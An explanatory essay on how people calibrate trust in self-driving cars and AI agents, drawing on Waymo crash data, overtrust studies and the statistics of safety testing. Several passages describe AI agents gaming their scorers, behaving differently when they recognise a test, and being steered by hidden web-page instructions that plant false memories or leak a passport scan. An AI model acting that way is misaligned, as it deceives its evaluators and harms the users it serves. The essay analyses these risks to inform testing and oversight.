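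Newer cars protect people better, but that seems to explain little of why Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Other limitations are harder to correct. The figures exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more at night. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its totals also combine many versions of the software, so they measure the fleet's past safety better than the safety of the version a passenger will ride in next.

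The method has had some outside scrutiny. It follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. But the crash counts come from reports that Waymo files with NHTSA, under the same kind of duty that Cruise failed to meet. A count of injuries would still have included Cruise's crash, but the company's omission hid what the car did after the first impact, which engineers and regulators needed to know to prevent a repeat.

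Waymo is very probably safer than the average human driver on the streets where it operates, since these objections together are far too small to offset an 82% reduction. It is still unclear how Waymo compares with better drivers, whether it reduces deaths, and how safe it is in other conditions.

### Why people still distrust the cars

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 65% of Americans surveyed said that a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% said the driverless car was safer. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one.

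Many people who live where self-driving cars operate still doubt their safety. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County remain sceptical of the safety of services such as Waymo, which has driven 67 million driverless miles there. In Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, only 36% of respondents in FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* considered autonomous vehicles safe. That question covered every company's cars, including Tesla's, so respondents may have had good reason to be less confident than Waymo's record alone would justify.

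In surveys, more people say they are open to using a driverless car than say they would trust one. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* describes a Cox Automotive study in which 55% were open to using a driverless taxi. This is consistent with the lower trust found in other polls, since people also get into ordinary taxis without much confidence in the driver. Kelley Blue Book reports that when the motoring organisation AAA asked directly about trust, 15% of respondents in 2022 said they would trust a self-driving car. The figure fell to 9% in 2024 and was 13% in 2025.

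Some of this distrust is a mistake about the facts, but crash rates address only some of people's worries. In the YouGov survey, 59% named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share named job losses for drivers, and 40% worried about who would be liable after an accident. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports on an analysis of 2021 survey answers in which about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. A taxi driver who expects to lose her livelihood could accept every figure in Waymo's table and still oppose the company. Surveys that ask only whether she is comfortable with driverless cars can't distinguish this objection from distrust of the cars.

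People who have ridden in self-driving cars like them better than people who haven't. Pew Research Center found that 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riders were probably less nervous to begin with, but Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in the Cox survey said the experience had improved their opinion.

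A single ride is weak evidence of safety, though. Suppose a driverless taxi had 21 serious crashes per million miles, a hundred times the rate of the average human driver. About 99.99% of five-mile rides would still end without a serious crash. The passenger learns something useful, that the car brakes smoothly and waits for pedestrians, but she would probably have enjoyed a ride in the dangerous taxi too. Her new trust in a Waymo may be well placed, but the published figures are a much better reason for it than her ride.

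### Positive trust balance

Waymo could publish those figures only after its cars had driven the miles. Someone first had to decide, with much less evidence, to let them start. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a way to make that decision.

The usual standard is a *positive risk balance*, meaning the car causes less harm than comparable human drivers. Koopman and Wagner accept it as a goal but point out that nobody can confirm it in advance. The most convincing evidence comes from large-scale use, but a company is supposed to have convincing evidence before that use begins.

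More testing helps less than one might hope because there are so many kinds of rare events. Suppose there are 50 kinds, each occurring about once every 100 million miles, and a company collects 100 million miles of driving. It can expect to see about 32 of the kinds and miss about 18. Together, the missed kinds will occur about once every 5.4 million miles, so a large fleet would soon meet situations that its developers had never seen. Simulation doesn't solve this, because developers can only simulate situations they have thought of.

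Koopman and Wagner therefore accept an uncertain forecast of safety at the start, but only if it comes with engineering practice, feedback and safety culture that give people reason to expect the company to find and fix what it missed. The table shows what each part might mean for the travel agent.

| Part | For a self-driving car | For the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | As much analysis, simulation and road testing as is practicable | Thousands of trial bookings, some with ambiguous dates or hidden instructions |
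| Engineering rigour | Never train the software on the data meant for checking it | Keep the trial bookings out of the agent's training |
| Feedback | Investigate near misses without waiting for crashes | Investigate every payment that the bank's limit blocked and every booking that a user had to correct |
| Safety culture | Don't release weak software on the excuse that an update will fix it | The same, and tell users about a leaked passport scan before they find out |

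Near misses are more common than crashes, so a company can learn from them sooner. In Texas, people have complained about driverless cars illegally passing school buses. Passing a bus illegally doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits a child, but a company following Koopman and Wagner's approach would treat each complaint as a warning.

The approach puts people outside the company at risk. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a car whose safety is uncertain, and in return she gets only the company's commitment to learn from what happens. Cruise shows how this can fail. Its car exposed a rare and dangerous flaw, as feedback is supposed to do, but the company left the flaw out of its report. Safety culture is also the hardest part for outsiders to judge in advance. A company can publish its test results, but outsiders mostly find out whether its employees are willing to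 report bad news when there is bad news to report.

Koopman and Wagner conclude that what matters most is whether people trust self-driving cars to be safe at least as much as they trust human-driven ones. This is a weaker standard than the four parts of their proposal. Waymo currently fails it in polls despite its safety record, and a careless company with good advertising might meet it. Their proposal is more useful for explaining when trust is justified than for setting how much trust people should feel.

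### What carries over to AI agents

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), the engineer Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA, argued that self-driving cars replace drivers' mistakes with human mistakes in the code. Waymo's later figures suggest that this can make driving much safer. But every car running the same software shares its flaws, whereas a tired driver endangers only one car. An AI travel agent that confuses May with June could likewise make that mistake for all its users at once.

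Cummings also argued that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it. A driverless taxi's software changes, as does the city it drives in. Koopman and Wagner note that a company couldn't afford to repeat a full road-testing programme before every update, so some of its confidence has to come from how it makes changes. The provider of an AI travel agent may likewise replace the underlying model overnight, and a traveller's hundred good trips are then weak evidence about the next one. But a thousand trial bookings on imitation websites cost far less than a thousand road trips, so the provider has little excuse for not repeating such tests after every change.

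The distinction between faults and attacks also applies to AI agents. Waymo's 271 million miles can't show what a determined attacker could do to the fleet. Hotels can send messages to the AI travel agent much more easily than a hacker can send them to a car.

Honest disclosure matters even more for agents than for cars. The San Francisco crash involved an injured woman, another driver and a video, and at least one other agency knew about the dragging. If an AI travel agent sends a passport scan to a stranger, the provider's logs may contain the only evidence, so the provider could leave the incident out of a report with much less risk that anyone would notice.

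Carmakers grade how much of the driving a car does, from no automation to full automation. They also specify the conditions in which an automated system may operate, such as certain streets in dry weather. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* recommends both ideas for agents. An agent should recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for and switch to a safe fallback. A certifier should require more evidence for more demanding uses, as aviation and automotive certifiers do.

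A provider could grade the travel agent in a similar way. At the lowest grade it would only suggest hotels, at the next it would book after the traveller approved, and at the highest it would book and pay without asking. The Tesla case suggests that the middle grade is risky, because a traveller who has approved fifty good bookings may approve the fifty-first without reading it, and the provider can then say she was in charge.

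### Where the comparison misleads

Driving is hard, but a driverless taxi works within fairly clear limits. It follows roads, obeys one set of traffic laws at a time, and can often stop if it doesn't know what to do. Waymo could also limit the number of cities where its taxis operate. An AI agent that books travel may open any website, and its provider can't map them all in advance or keep the agent away from difficult conditions. The agent also can't always stop safely. If it stops after paying for a flight but before booking a hotel, the traveller has a ticket but nowhere to stay.

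Crashes are also unusually easy to count. A Waymo's sensors register very light contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle crashes, the collision changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. No similar sensor detects when an AI agent passes over a better hotel. Even if developers could count an agent's mistakes, they would need a common unit, like miles driven, to calculate an error rate. Miles are roughly comparable, but an agent's tasks can range from booking a bus ticket to planning a conference trip. There is also no human benchmark, because people's booking mistakes aren't recorded the way police record crashes. People who want a table like Waymo's before they trust an agent may wait a long time, and if one appears, they will need to know which failures it counts.

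A passenger in a self-driving taxi gives an address, and both she and the company can tell whether she has arrived. Loyalty seems unimportant here because the largest harm the taxi can do, a crash, is one its owner also wants to avoid. The travel agent's provider has no such reason to avoid a 240-euro hotel. The history of self-driving cars gives good evidence that safety and honesty are separate, since Cruise failed at both in different ways within a day. It gives very little evidence about loyalty, and could leave the impression that a safe machine from an honest company is enough.

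The last difference is that an AI agent may look for ways to deceive its testers. Engineers think of a car's attacker as someone outside it, and they don't expect the braking software to try to deceive them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, however, looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. A driving test can underestimate a car's danger because it is too easy, but an agent could also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and more of the same testing would not correct for that.

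### Cars that contain AI agents

Some researchers now expect self-driving cars and AI agents to merge. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, discuss cars with AI agents that remember a passenger's preferences, interpret what she wants and use outside services. They note that existing car security standards assume components with fixed, well-defined behaviour. These standards cover forged messages on the car's network, for example, but not a false memory that changes how an agent interprets what the passenger wants.

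Eslami and Yu propose splitting the work into three parts, so that no single part can interpret the passenger's wishes, choose how to drive and also approve the result.

1. A *personal agent* talks to the passenger, remembers her preferences, consults services such as maps, and turns what she says into a goal. It can't propose a manoeuvre.
2. A *driving strategy agent* takes that goal, adds information about traffic and rules, and proposes a route or a lane change. It can't operate the brakes or steering.
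3. A *safety check* compares each proposal with fixed rules about collisions, acceleration, road shape and traffic law. It contains no AI agent and remembers nothing between decisions, so nobody can persuade it or plant a false memory in it.

Suppose the traveller lands in Lisbon, gets into such a car and says that she is late for her talk. The personal agent records that she wants to arrive quickly, and the driving strategy agent proposes squeezing into a gap in the next lane. The safety check calculates that the gap is too small and blocks the move, so her urgency influences the drive without overriding the rule that prevents a crash.

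This is a sensible way to limit what an agent can do, and it resembles the bank's refusal to pay more than 900 euros. However, it is a design, and it depends on the check receiving accurate information. If someone has interfered with the sensors that measure the gap, the check may apply the correct rule to a false measurement.

Eslami and Yu also separate an agent's abilities from the car's driving automation. They describe six levels of agency, from simple rules with no memory to agents that set their own goals, and a car at any level of driving automation might have an agent at any of these six levels. The traveller could rent a car that she has to drive entirely herself, but whose agent remembers her trips, negotiates with charging stations and pays them. A regulator who classified cars only by driving automation would put this one in the lowest category, even though its agent might know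 where she goes every evening.

On her second night, she asks the car to take her somewhere good for dinner. A restaurant has hidden an instruction on its web page for visiting agents to remember it as her favourite, and the personal agent does so. The driving strategy agent plans a route there, and the safety check finds that every turn is legal and every gap is wide enough. She arrives safely, but the restaurant is bad, and the car may take her back the next night because the false memory is still stored.

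A restaurant could get the same result without hiding anything on its page by paying the car's provider. The safety check would correctly pass that drive too, because its rules are about collisions. Engineers can write those rules in advance because they know what a collision is and everyone wants to avoid one. Nobody can write a similar rule for a good dinner without asking the traveller what she likes, and the restaurant has paid to influence the part of the car that asks her.

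## How do people decide how much to trust an agent?

The traveller can't see the false memory or the payment that sent her car to a bad restaurant. She has only one poor dinner, several smooth drives and a general impression of the car to help her decide whether to let it choose again tomorrow.

Researchers studied how people decide whether to trust automation long before anyone sold AI agents, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is what the person then does. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still not rely on it, for example because she has no time to switch it on.

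People can trust a machine too much and rely on it when they shouldn't, or trust it too little and leave it idle when it would be useful. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on their navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers.

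Someone's trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See also ask how finely trust distinguishes good machines from bad ones, which they call resolution. If the traveller would trust an agent that is right half the time nearly as much as one that is almost never wrong, her trust has poor resolution. The two also ask how specific trust is to particular tasks and times, such as the weeks after the provider replaces the underlying model.

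### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three bases of trust, which they credit to earlier work by Lee and Moray. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether that method suits the task. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Performance and process roughly match the extrinsic and intrinsic sources of trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe. Purpose is separate from both, and the traveller would learn something about it if she found out that the provider takes no commissions.

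People also infer one basis for trust from another. After a run of good bookings, the traveller may conclude that the agent uses a sensible method and that the company behind it acts in her interest. Inferring the company's intentions this way is fairly safe with cockpit automation, but not with a provider that takes commissions.

According to Lee and See, trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. This helps if the agent makes one odd mistake, but if the traveller is wrong about the motives, she may excuse bookings that should have warned her.

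### When is it worth delegating?

How much trust is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct booking saves the traveller $20 worth of time and a wrong one costs her $600. Let *p* be the probability that the agent books correctly. She can also spend $5 worth of time on a check that catches every error before the agent pays, in which case she makes the booking herself and saves nothing. Compared with doing it all herself, her average gain is:

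- **Delegating without a check:** 20*p* − 600(1 − *p*)
- **Delegating with a check:** 20*p* − 5

Delegating without a check is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 600(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above 600/620, or about 96.8%. With the check, delegating is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 5, so *p* only has to be above 25%. Adding the check is worthwhile when 600(1 − *p*) is greater than 5, which means that *p* must be below 1 − 5/600, or about 99.2%.

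| Agent's reliability | Gain without a check | Gain with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$476.00 | −$1.00 | Book it herself |
| 90% | −$42.00 | $13.00 | Delegate and check |
| 98% | $7.60 | $14.60 | Delegate and check |
| 99.5% | $16.90 | $14.90 | Delegate without a check |

An agent that gets nine bookings in ten right can be useful under supervision but too unreliable to leave alone. The accuracy it needs to work unsupervised also rises with the loss a mistake would cause. If mishandling a user's passport scan would cost $20,000, and letting the agent handle it unchecked would save $20, the agent would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for the saving to outweigh the risk. The user could therefore reasonably leave the same agent alone with one task and not with another.

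She is unlikely to learn *p* from her own trips. Even if the agent never made a mistake, she would need about 92 bookings to be 95% confident that *p* was above the first threshold, and about 358 to be as confident that it was above the second.

Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches a fraction *c* of errors, it saves her 600(1 − *p*)*c* on average. With these numbers, if a $5 check catches less than 26% of errors, she does better either to book the trip herself or to leave the agent alone, however reliable the agent is.

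### Following a robot through smoke

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. It took some volunteers straight there, but led others into the wrong room first and circled twice inside. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

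In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* gives a total of 42 volunteers, most of them students, including those in smaller variations of the experiment. In one variation, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

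Only 13 people saw the robot fail, so even if all of them then followed it, the true share of people who would do so could be as low as about 80%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes.

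The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Lee and See's three bases offer another explanation. The volunteers had evidence that the robot performed badly, but apparently strong evidence about its purpose, since it was labeled for emergency use. They could reasonably have guessed that a robot that was bad at finding conference rooms might still know the fire exits, although nobody had shown them that it did.

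### Reading an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something much closer to the travel agent. The study included 248 people recruited online, after exclusions. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, which wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. One group only watched, while the other groups could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions as it worked, or do both.

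The researchers asked each person whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six plans were flawless, so someone who trusted every plan would score 50%. The four groups scored between 50% and 51%.

The figures for the 63 people who only watched show why. The share who trusted each plan follows from their calibration scores.

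| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Flawless | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Flawless | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Flawless | 81% | 6% |

This is about as poor as resolution gets. The agent's success rate ran from 0% to 98%, while trust stayed between 79% and 94%.

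Some of the flaws were hard to see. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who had forgotten it. The scoring was also harsh, because a person who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated even though the agent usually paid the bill correctly.

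Letting people intervene helped with some tasks and hurt with others. People who could correct the agent's actions raised its success on the Japan trip from 6% to about 23%, mostly by noticing that it had chosen an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the flights, the agent succeeded 98% of the time when it worked alone and 90% to 92% when people could intervene. That difference was not statistically significant, but people who edited the alarm plan did significantly worse than those who couldn't. In the delegation calculation, a perfect check is well worth $5 when the agent succeeds 98% of the time, but these people's checks may have introduced more errors than they removed. Taking part also raised their mental load and lowered their confidence.

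The agent used an old model, the money was imaginary, and participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. People spending their own money would probably read more carefully. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might be no easier to spot in a well-organised plan.

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it acts unless the user tells it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 used it in their own work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages), compared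 with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is less impressed by the same numbers, and writes in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's own breakdown, people supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

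Anthropic cautions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who didn't give up on the agent, so they may have been more trusting from the start. And programmers can run code to see whether it works, which the traveller can't do with a hotel.

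In a second study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. If careful reading takes ten seconds and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a user spends about 28 hours reading for each dangerous request she finds. Skipping the reading is sensible unless the damage would be worse for her than losing those 28 hours.

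To test whether people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

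Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, so it had an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline within sessions may also partly reflect who got that far, if people who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth request sooner. But only a very large bias could have reduced a good score to 13.6%. Willison, who has no product at stake, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

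Catching 13.6% of errors is well below the 26% that the traveller would need to justify spending $5 on a check. A reflexive click costs far less than $5, so it may still be worth making. If it cost her ten cents and caught errors at the testers' rate, it would lower the reliability at which delegating starts to pay from 96.8% to 96.3%. That half-point drop is too small to justify giving her card to an agent that she wouldn't otherwise trust with it.

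### Learning, habit or fatigue?

People may let an agent do more over time because they have learned from its record that it deserves more trust, because they have stopped thinking about whether to trust it, or because they are too tired to check what it does. These explanations predict different behaviour.

| Observation | If users are learning | If it is habit | If it is fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
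| The agent makes a visible mistake | They check similar tasks more closely | Little changes | Little changes while they are tired |
| The user comes back after a night's sleep | Little changes | Little changes | They catch more |
| Two groups get agents that differ only in reliability | They check the worse agent more | They check both equally | They check both equally |

About 83% of the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session missed it. They were still fairly fresh, so fatigue can't explain most of those misses. Fatigue may explain why the share who caught the command fell from about 17% to 5%, although a habit can also form within 50 clicks. Automatic approval rises over hundreds of sessions, which is far too slow to be caused by tiredness within a session, so the rise comes from learning, habit, or less trusting users leaving.

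There is some evidence that people learn how much to trust an agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so staff were relying more on an agent that had become better. Users also still exercise some judgment, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, though only 3% of its requests for permission. But they may reject a plan just because they want something else, which takes less vigilance than noticing a dangerous command among safe ones.

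Other results suggest that people don't reliably learn from experience how much to trust an agent. The volunteers who followed the robot in the smoke had already seen it fail. In He and colleagues' study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had completed the task.

A person's general tendency to trust doesn't reliably predict how well they judge how much to trust an agent. He et al. found that people with a stronger tendency to trust were slightly worse at this, but Lee and See describe an older experiment in which the people most inclined to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the least inclined caught 18.7%.

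I think that habit explains most of how people respond to a single permission request, and that nobody yet knows how much it contributes to their decision to turn the requests off. To find out, a company would have to follow the same consenting users for months, randomly assign them agents of different reliability, and plant harmless errors at random moments. Anthropic's test planted errors but used one request per person and didn't vary the agent's reliability. Usage logs can't replace such an experiment, because a user who has rightly learned to trust a good agent and a user who has stopped reading the requests both click "approve".

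### Fluent and human-like agents

The way a machine communicates can change how much people trust it without changing how well it works. Lee and See start from evidence that people respond to technology socially. In one line of research, software that said "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, placed people in a simulated emergency where a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. This helps if the robot knows the way out, but an explanation from a robot that is lost may lead people the wrong way.

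He and colleagues suspect the same thing happened with their agent's plans, which were tidy and well structured whether or not they would work. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Another said the agent's "very robotic" manner made it difficult to trust. Both participants judged the agent partly by its style, and the second would presumably have trusted a chattier version more.

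These studies don't measure how much a human-like manner matters by itself. That would require comparing two versions of one agent that have the same error rate but talk differently. The book-buying experiment described earlier, in which a chatbot's persuasion influenced far more people than product placement did, suggests that the effect could be large. Manner also matters more for agents than for older machines, because a language model writes equally well when it is wrong. For example, a travel-booking agent that has confused May with June will still send a polite, well-formatted confirmation.

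### What helps people judge better

Designers have had some success with systems that only give advice. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance, but so would a feature that made people doubt everything, and calibration also requires that people not trust a system too little. Showing how confident the system is can help people calibrate their trust, but another study cited by He and colleagues found that this alone was not enough to improve decisions. Explanations have reduced both over-reliance and under-use in some experiments, but the results are inconsistent.

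It isn't clear how much of this carries over to agents. A traveller who has to work out her own answer before seeing the agent's loses most of the time she hoped to save.

Evidence seems to work better when people get it while they are deciding. In the evacuation experiment, people hesitated after mistakes made during the fire but not after mistakes made before it. In He and colleagues' study, only 11% of those who just watched distrusted the currency plan when they read it, while 48% distrusted the result after seeing the agent carry it out, which would have been too late with real money. He and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having the agent do a trial run first so that people can see the simulated outcome before deciding where to step in.

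An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This directs the user's attention better than asking at every step would, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic's automated check makes the agent safer for people who judge it badly, rather than improving their judgment. If a free check caught 89% of the travel agent's errors, delegating would become worthwhile at a reliability of about 77% instead of 96.8%. However, Anthropic designed its check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and measured the 89% on clearly dangerous commands. A hotel booking for the wrong month looks just like one for the right month. If the check has to interpret "5/6" from the same email, it may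 make the same mistake as the agent.

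## What evidence would show that an agent is trustworthy?

A provider can run trial bookings and count the failures to find out whether its travel agent and its automated checks make the same mistakes. But even if all 300 bookings in a trial are right, the agent could still have a failure rate of one in 200, because an agent that fails that often on average would complete 300 bookings without a mistake about 22% of the time.

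### What 300 clean runs prove

Let *p* be the agent's chance of failing on one booking. If the bookings are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider can then work out which failure rate would make its clean record a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

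*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a trial of *n* runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A provider that sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. It needs 300 runs without a failure to claim a rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 to claim at most 0.1%. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the provider needs about 474 runs to claim 1%.

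Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the exact version of this formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered roughly 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now reports 271.3 million miles, just short of the distance at which even a record without deaths would support the claim.

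That is the best case, because some deaths are likely. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The safer the cars become, the harder their safety is to measure, because testers measure it by counting failures. An agent's rarest failures are hard to measure for the same reason. A provider that wanted to claim fewer than one leaked passport scan in 100,000 bookings would need 300,000 runs without a leak.

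*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this kind of reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Builders take precautions that already give people grounds for some confidence, so the better question is how much the driving adds. Suppose reviewers who have studied the travel agent's design are 90% sure that it always handles dates correctly, and think that otherwise it gets 1% of them wrong. A hundred clean bookings should raise their confidence to about 96%. The 3/*n* rule, applied to the same hundred bookings, can't exclude a failure rate of 3%. The reviewers can make a stronger claim because they started out 90% sure, and somebody has to be able to justify that starting figure.

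### When the count stops applying

The rule assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that future bookings will be like the trial ones. According to the mailing-list message, such assumptions are normally wrong for cars but useful for exposing inflated claims. A record that is too short under these ideal conditions is also too short under realistic ones.

An update to the model violates the first assumption, because the 300 clean runs came from the old agent. A provider that updates the model every month therefore needs 300 new runs every month.

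The rule is even less reliable against attackers, because they choose what the agent reads. This is also why attacks have no stable failure rate. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the agent forward a passport scan. A trial of 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, and the provider's claim of a failure rate below 1% will be true for random wordings. But an attacker who keeps trying until he finds that wording can put it on every page he controls, and the agent will then fail every time it visits one.

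More test runs don't help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it never oversteps its authority in trials but does so in 5% of real bookings. After 10,000 trials, the provider would confidently but wrongly put the rate below 0.03%. In 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, declined to make a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests had found no flagrant misconduct, but the model mentioned so often that it might be under test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Good behaviour in those tests was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, though this doesn't show that it would have behaved worse.

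Each of these problems does most damage to a different property.

| Property | What the provider would like to claim | What undermines 300 clean runs | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The agent rarely cancels something important by mistake | An update changes the failure rate | Repeating the trial after every change |
| Security | The agent rarely obeys hidden instructions | An attacker picks the page | Paying people to attack it, and limits outside the agent, such as the bank's |
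| Trustworthiness, where it goes beyond both | The agent serves the traveller and stays within its authority when nobody is looking | The agent, or its provider, behaves differently under test | Trials that look like real bookings, checks on real bookings afterwards, and a look at the provider's contracts |

The division is rough, since an update can also open a new route for attackers. The provider in the last row could mislead a tester even without a clever agent, by switching off its hotel commissions for accounts it knows belong to auditors.

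A count of failures also depends on somebody recognising them, and 300 bookings at the partner hotel would pass a checklist of dates, prices and names.

### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

An agent that can do a task may not do it consistently, and the best-known measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, mainly captures whether an agent can do a task. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

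A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so raising the required success rate by 30 percentage points shortens the horizon about tenfold. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error, so the exact figures are out of date.

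If the same curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds by my arithmetic. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because such figures are fragile. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow along a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have. Even so, the 99% horizon would have to double about nine times to grow from seven seconds to an hour.

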